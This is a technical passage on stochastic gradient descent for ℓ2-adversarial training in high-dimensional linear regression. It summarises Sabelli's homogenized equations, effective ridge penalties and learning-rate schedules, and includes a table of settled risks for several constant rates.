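The trained models so far have all minimised the training loss exactly. In practice, people train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights slightly after each example or small batch. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses SGD with Euclidean perturbations when each step uses one fresh example and the number of steps is proportional to p. After tp steps, SGD has used t examples per weight, so t corresponds to the sample ratio δ.

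At each step the adversary replaces the new input x with x + Δ, where Δ is the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the weights then change as follows:

θ ← θ + (η/p) · r′ · (x + Δ)

Here η is the learning rate and r′ = y − (x + Δ)·θ is the error on the perturbed example, with |r′| = |r| + ε‖θ‖. Without an adversary, a step with η = 1 would remove nearly all of the model's error on the new example, because the squared length of x is close to p. Training can't start from θ = 0, because the worst perturbation has no defined direction there.

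### Two equations for the whole run

Start with weights in a random direction. During the run, they keep the form they had in the proportional limit: cθ0 plus a vector of length d√p in a random direction at right angles to θ0. For independent features, Sabelli's differential equations reduce to two:

rate of change of c = η · (P − (P + Q)c)

rate of change of d² = η² · AR − 2η(P + Q)d²

The coefficients are P = 1 + kε/A and Q = ε² + kεA, where A is √SR/N as before and AR is the adversarial risk at the training budget. Both risks can be computed from c and d² using SR = σ² + (1 − c)²V² + d² and N² = c²V² + d².

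P measures the pull towards the true weights, and Q measures the pull towards zero. The term η²·AR comes from the randomness of single examples. Each update has a squared length of about η²·AR, almost all of it in directions unrelated to θ0. Over p steps, these squared lengths add up to about η²·AR in units of p.

Sabelli also writes the path as a pair of Volterra equations, in which the present value depends on an integral over the past. For independent features, the equations for SR and N² contain the same integral:

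∫ η² · AR(s) · exp(−2η ∫ (P + Q) du) ds

The outer integral runs over all earlier times s, and the inner one runs from s to the present. Each past update contributes its squared length, reduced by the pull since then. Without an adversary, P + Q = 1 and AR = SR, so the equation for SR becomes linear. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (2022) solves this case for a constant learning rate. With an adversary, the equation is nonlinear because P and Q depend on the risks. Sabelli extends the framework of *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (2023), which treats ordinary training, by also tracking the weight norm.

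The theorem behind these equations proves that a run's risks stay close to the deterministic path over any fixed range of t, with probability approaching 1 as p grows. The deviation is at most of order p^(−a) for any a below 1/2. The theorem allows correlated features and learning rates that change smoothly over time.

Sabelli simulated this result by running SGD 30 times with η = 0.3 and ε = 0.3. The j-th feature had variance (j/p)^1.25. As p increased, the range of adversarial risk across the 30 runs narrowed around the predicted path. All of Sabelli's regression simulations use noiseless labels, so they do not test how label noise enters the equations.

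### The ratio that governs the run

For a given budget ε, P and Q depend only on the ratio N/√SR. Dividing them gives an effective ridge penalty:

μ = Q/P = (ε² + kεA)/(1 + kε/A)

This formula also gave the penalty of adversarial training with unlimited data, but here A takes its current value instead of its final one. On average, each step of adversarial SGD is a step of ridge regression with penalty μ and learning rate ηP. As the error shrinks relative to the weights, the effective penalty falls from a large value and the effective rate rises from about η.

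Ordinary SGD on this changing ridge problem is slightly less random. Its updates have squared length η²P²·SR, compared with η²·AR for adversarial SGD. The difference is η²(1 − k²)ε²N², which is about 1.4% of the total near the optimum when σ = V = 1 and ε = 0.5. Sabelli proves that over a fixed time the risks and norms of the two processes differ by at most a constant times ε². In simulations with p = 800 and ε = 0.3, adversarial risk under SGD on the ridge problem closely followed the predicted path for several constant learning rates.

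### Why no constant rate approaches the optimum steadily

For least squares without label noise, any η below 2 brings the weights steadily closer to θ0. Every example has zero error at θ0, so the updates shrink to zero as the weights approach it.

Adversarial training lacks this property even when the labels are exact, because the adversary creates an error of at least ε‖θ‖ on every example. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest adversarial risk at budget ε, and let g = P(θ − θ0) + Qθ be the average gradient at the current weights. The squared distance to θ* falls only if

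η < 2 · (θ − θ*)·g/(p · AR)

As θ approaches θ*, the numerator goes to zero while AR stays positive. With any constant learning rate, the weights eventually get close enough to θ* that the next steps push them away on average. Sabelli therefore concludes that no constant learning rate guarantees steady descent towards the optimum.

Half of this bound is the Polyak step size, the rate that brings the weights closer to θ* fastest. Another schedule, exact line search, picks the rate that lowers AR most at the next step. With independent features its rate is

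η = 1 − (lowest possible value of SR + μN²)/(current value of SR + μN²)

where μ is the current effective penalty. With σ = V = 1, ε = 0.5 and random starting weights of norm N = 1, this rate starts at 0.62 and falls to zero as the run approaches the optimum. Both schedules require knowledge of θ0, so they are benchmarks and not usable methods.

Sabelli compared the two schedules at p = 800 on noiseless labels, with features whose variances averaged 1. They performed similarly when the variances were nearly equal and their squares averaged 1.12. When the squares averaged 5.25, line search could give much smaller steps, because most of the remaining error was in directions where the inputs vary little. A larger attack budget reduced this difference because it raises the effective penalty, which acts equally in all directions.

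### Where a constant rate ends up

Setting both rates of change to zero gives the state in which a run with a constant rate settles:

c = 1/(1 + μ)

d² = η · AR/(2(P + Q))

For correlated features, Sabelli shows that the weight along a direction with variance s converges to s/(s + μ) times the true weight, and describes the limit of SGD as the ridge solution with the final effective penalty. This description is accurate for any single direction, because the random fluctuation there vanishes as p grows. But the fluctuations over all p directions add up to d², so the final weights are the ridge solution plus a random vector.

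Sabelli's printed formula for the final risk omits the label noise that appears in the Volterra equations. The relations above include that noise through SR. The formula also assumes that N/√SR converges, but Sabelli proves only that this ratio stays between two positive bounds. In simulations at p = 800, the ratio did converge for a range of rates, budgets and feature variances, and its limit matched the predicted value in the runs where this was checked.

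Solving the two relations numerically for σ = V = 1 and a training and test budget of 0.5 gives these final states:

| Learning rate η | Effective penalty μ | c | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| limit as η → 0 | 0.933 | 0.517 | 1.233 | 1.758 |
| 0.01 | 0.922 | 0.520 | 1.234 | 1.767 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.542 | 1.252 | 1.852 |
| 0.3 | 0.740 | 0.575 | 1.325 | 2.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.672 | 0.598 | 1.441 | 2.365 |
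| 1 | 0.569 | 0.638 | 2.000 | 3.593 |

With any constant learning rate, SGD ends at a higher SR and a higher AR than the end of the optimal curve. Above a rate of about 0.24, the final model has a higher AR than the zero predictor. The penalty weakens as the rate grows, because the random part raises N by a larger proportion than it raises √SR.

For small rates, AR rises by P for each unit of SR and by Q for each unit of N². The random part adds d² to both, so it raises AR by (P + Q)d², which is η·AR/2. The change in c has only a second-order effect, because AR is at its minimum there. A constant rate of 0.1 therefore raises adversarial risk by about 5%, close to the 5.3% in the table. This agrees with *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (2023), which describes the general result that SGD with a fixed rate on a strongly convex problem keeps a variance proportional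 to the rate.

The SGD solution lies off the optimal curve by an amount of order η at every training budget, including 0. Its excess SR over the point on the curve with the same weight norm is about η·AR/(2P), where AR is evaluated at the training budget. With η = 0.1, the excess is 0.05 for a training budget of 0 and 0.074 for a budget of 0.5.

A small training budget also loses much of its benefit for standard risk. For the exact minimiser with finite δ above 1 and noisy labels, a small budget always lowers SR. For SGD with a small constant rate, the settled value is, to first order in η and ε,

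SR = σ² + (ησ²/2) · (1 + kε(V/σ − σ/V))

This falls with ε only if the noise level σ exceeds the signal size V. The adversary makes training remove random weights faster, but it also increases the error on every example, which makes the random updates larger. When σ = V, the two effects cancel.

Without label noise, the true weights minimise both risks for training budgets below 0.798, but SGD with a constant rate still settles at a higher AR, about ε²V²(1 + η). With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the exact values are an SR of 0.0023V² and an AR of 0.276V², compared with 0 and 0.250V² for the true weights. The relative increase in AR is twice the earlier one because the cross term of AR depends on √SR, which rises steeply from zero.

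Training diverges if the learning rate η is too high. When the weights have a very large norm, SR and N² are both close to d², so A is close to 1 and AR is close to (P + Q)d². By the second equation, the weights then shrink if η is below 2 and grow if it is above 2. This threshold is the same as in least squares and doesn't depend on the training budget. Sabelli proves that the adversarial risk stays bounded for rates below 1.

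### Small rates and falling rates

As η goes to 0, d² goes to 0 and c approaches the shrinkage factor of the robust optimum for unlimited data. Sabelli proves this convergence for noiseless labels and any feature covariance, and recovers the two thresholds that Xing and colleagues found.

The limits are again taken in order, with p growing first, then the length of the run, and the rate going to zero last. The number of examples per weight needed to remove the effect of the starting weights is proportional to 1/η, so a small rate does not help without enough data. The following values come from integrating the two equations with σ = V = 1, a training and test budget of 0.5 and random starting weights of norm 1. After ten examples per weight, AR is 3.62 at a rate of 0.01, 1.89 at 0.1 and 2.37 at 0.5. At the smallest rate the weights have barely moved from their starting point, and at the largest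 they have settled at a poor model. With the same number of examples, the exact minimiser of the training loss reaches an AR of 1.842 and the best possible method reaches 1.816.

A falling rate avoids the choice between speed and accuracy. Suppose that a run has already come close to the optimum and that its rate then falls as η = 1/((P + Q)t). Substituting this into the second equation gives

d² = AR/((P + Q)²t)

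This equals the large-δ formula for the random part of the exact minimiser's weights, with t in place of δ. In the example it is 0.0033 at 100 examples per weight, consistent with the 0.003 found earlier for the minimiser. To leading order, the weights from a single pass with the right schedule are therefore no more random than the exact minimiser's.

The Polyak step size falls at this rate automatically. Near the optimum, when most of the remaining error is random, it is approximately (P + Q)d²/AR, and substituting this into the second equation gives the same d². A learner without access to θ0 would have to estimate P + Q, which is 2.29 in the example, from the current error and weight norm. If the estimate is f times the true value, with f below 2, d² is multiplied by 1/(f(2 − f)), so an error of 20% in either direction increases d² by about 4%.
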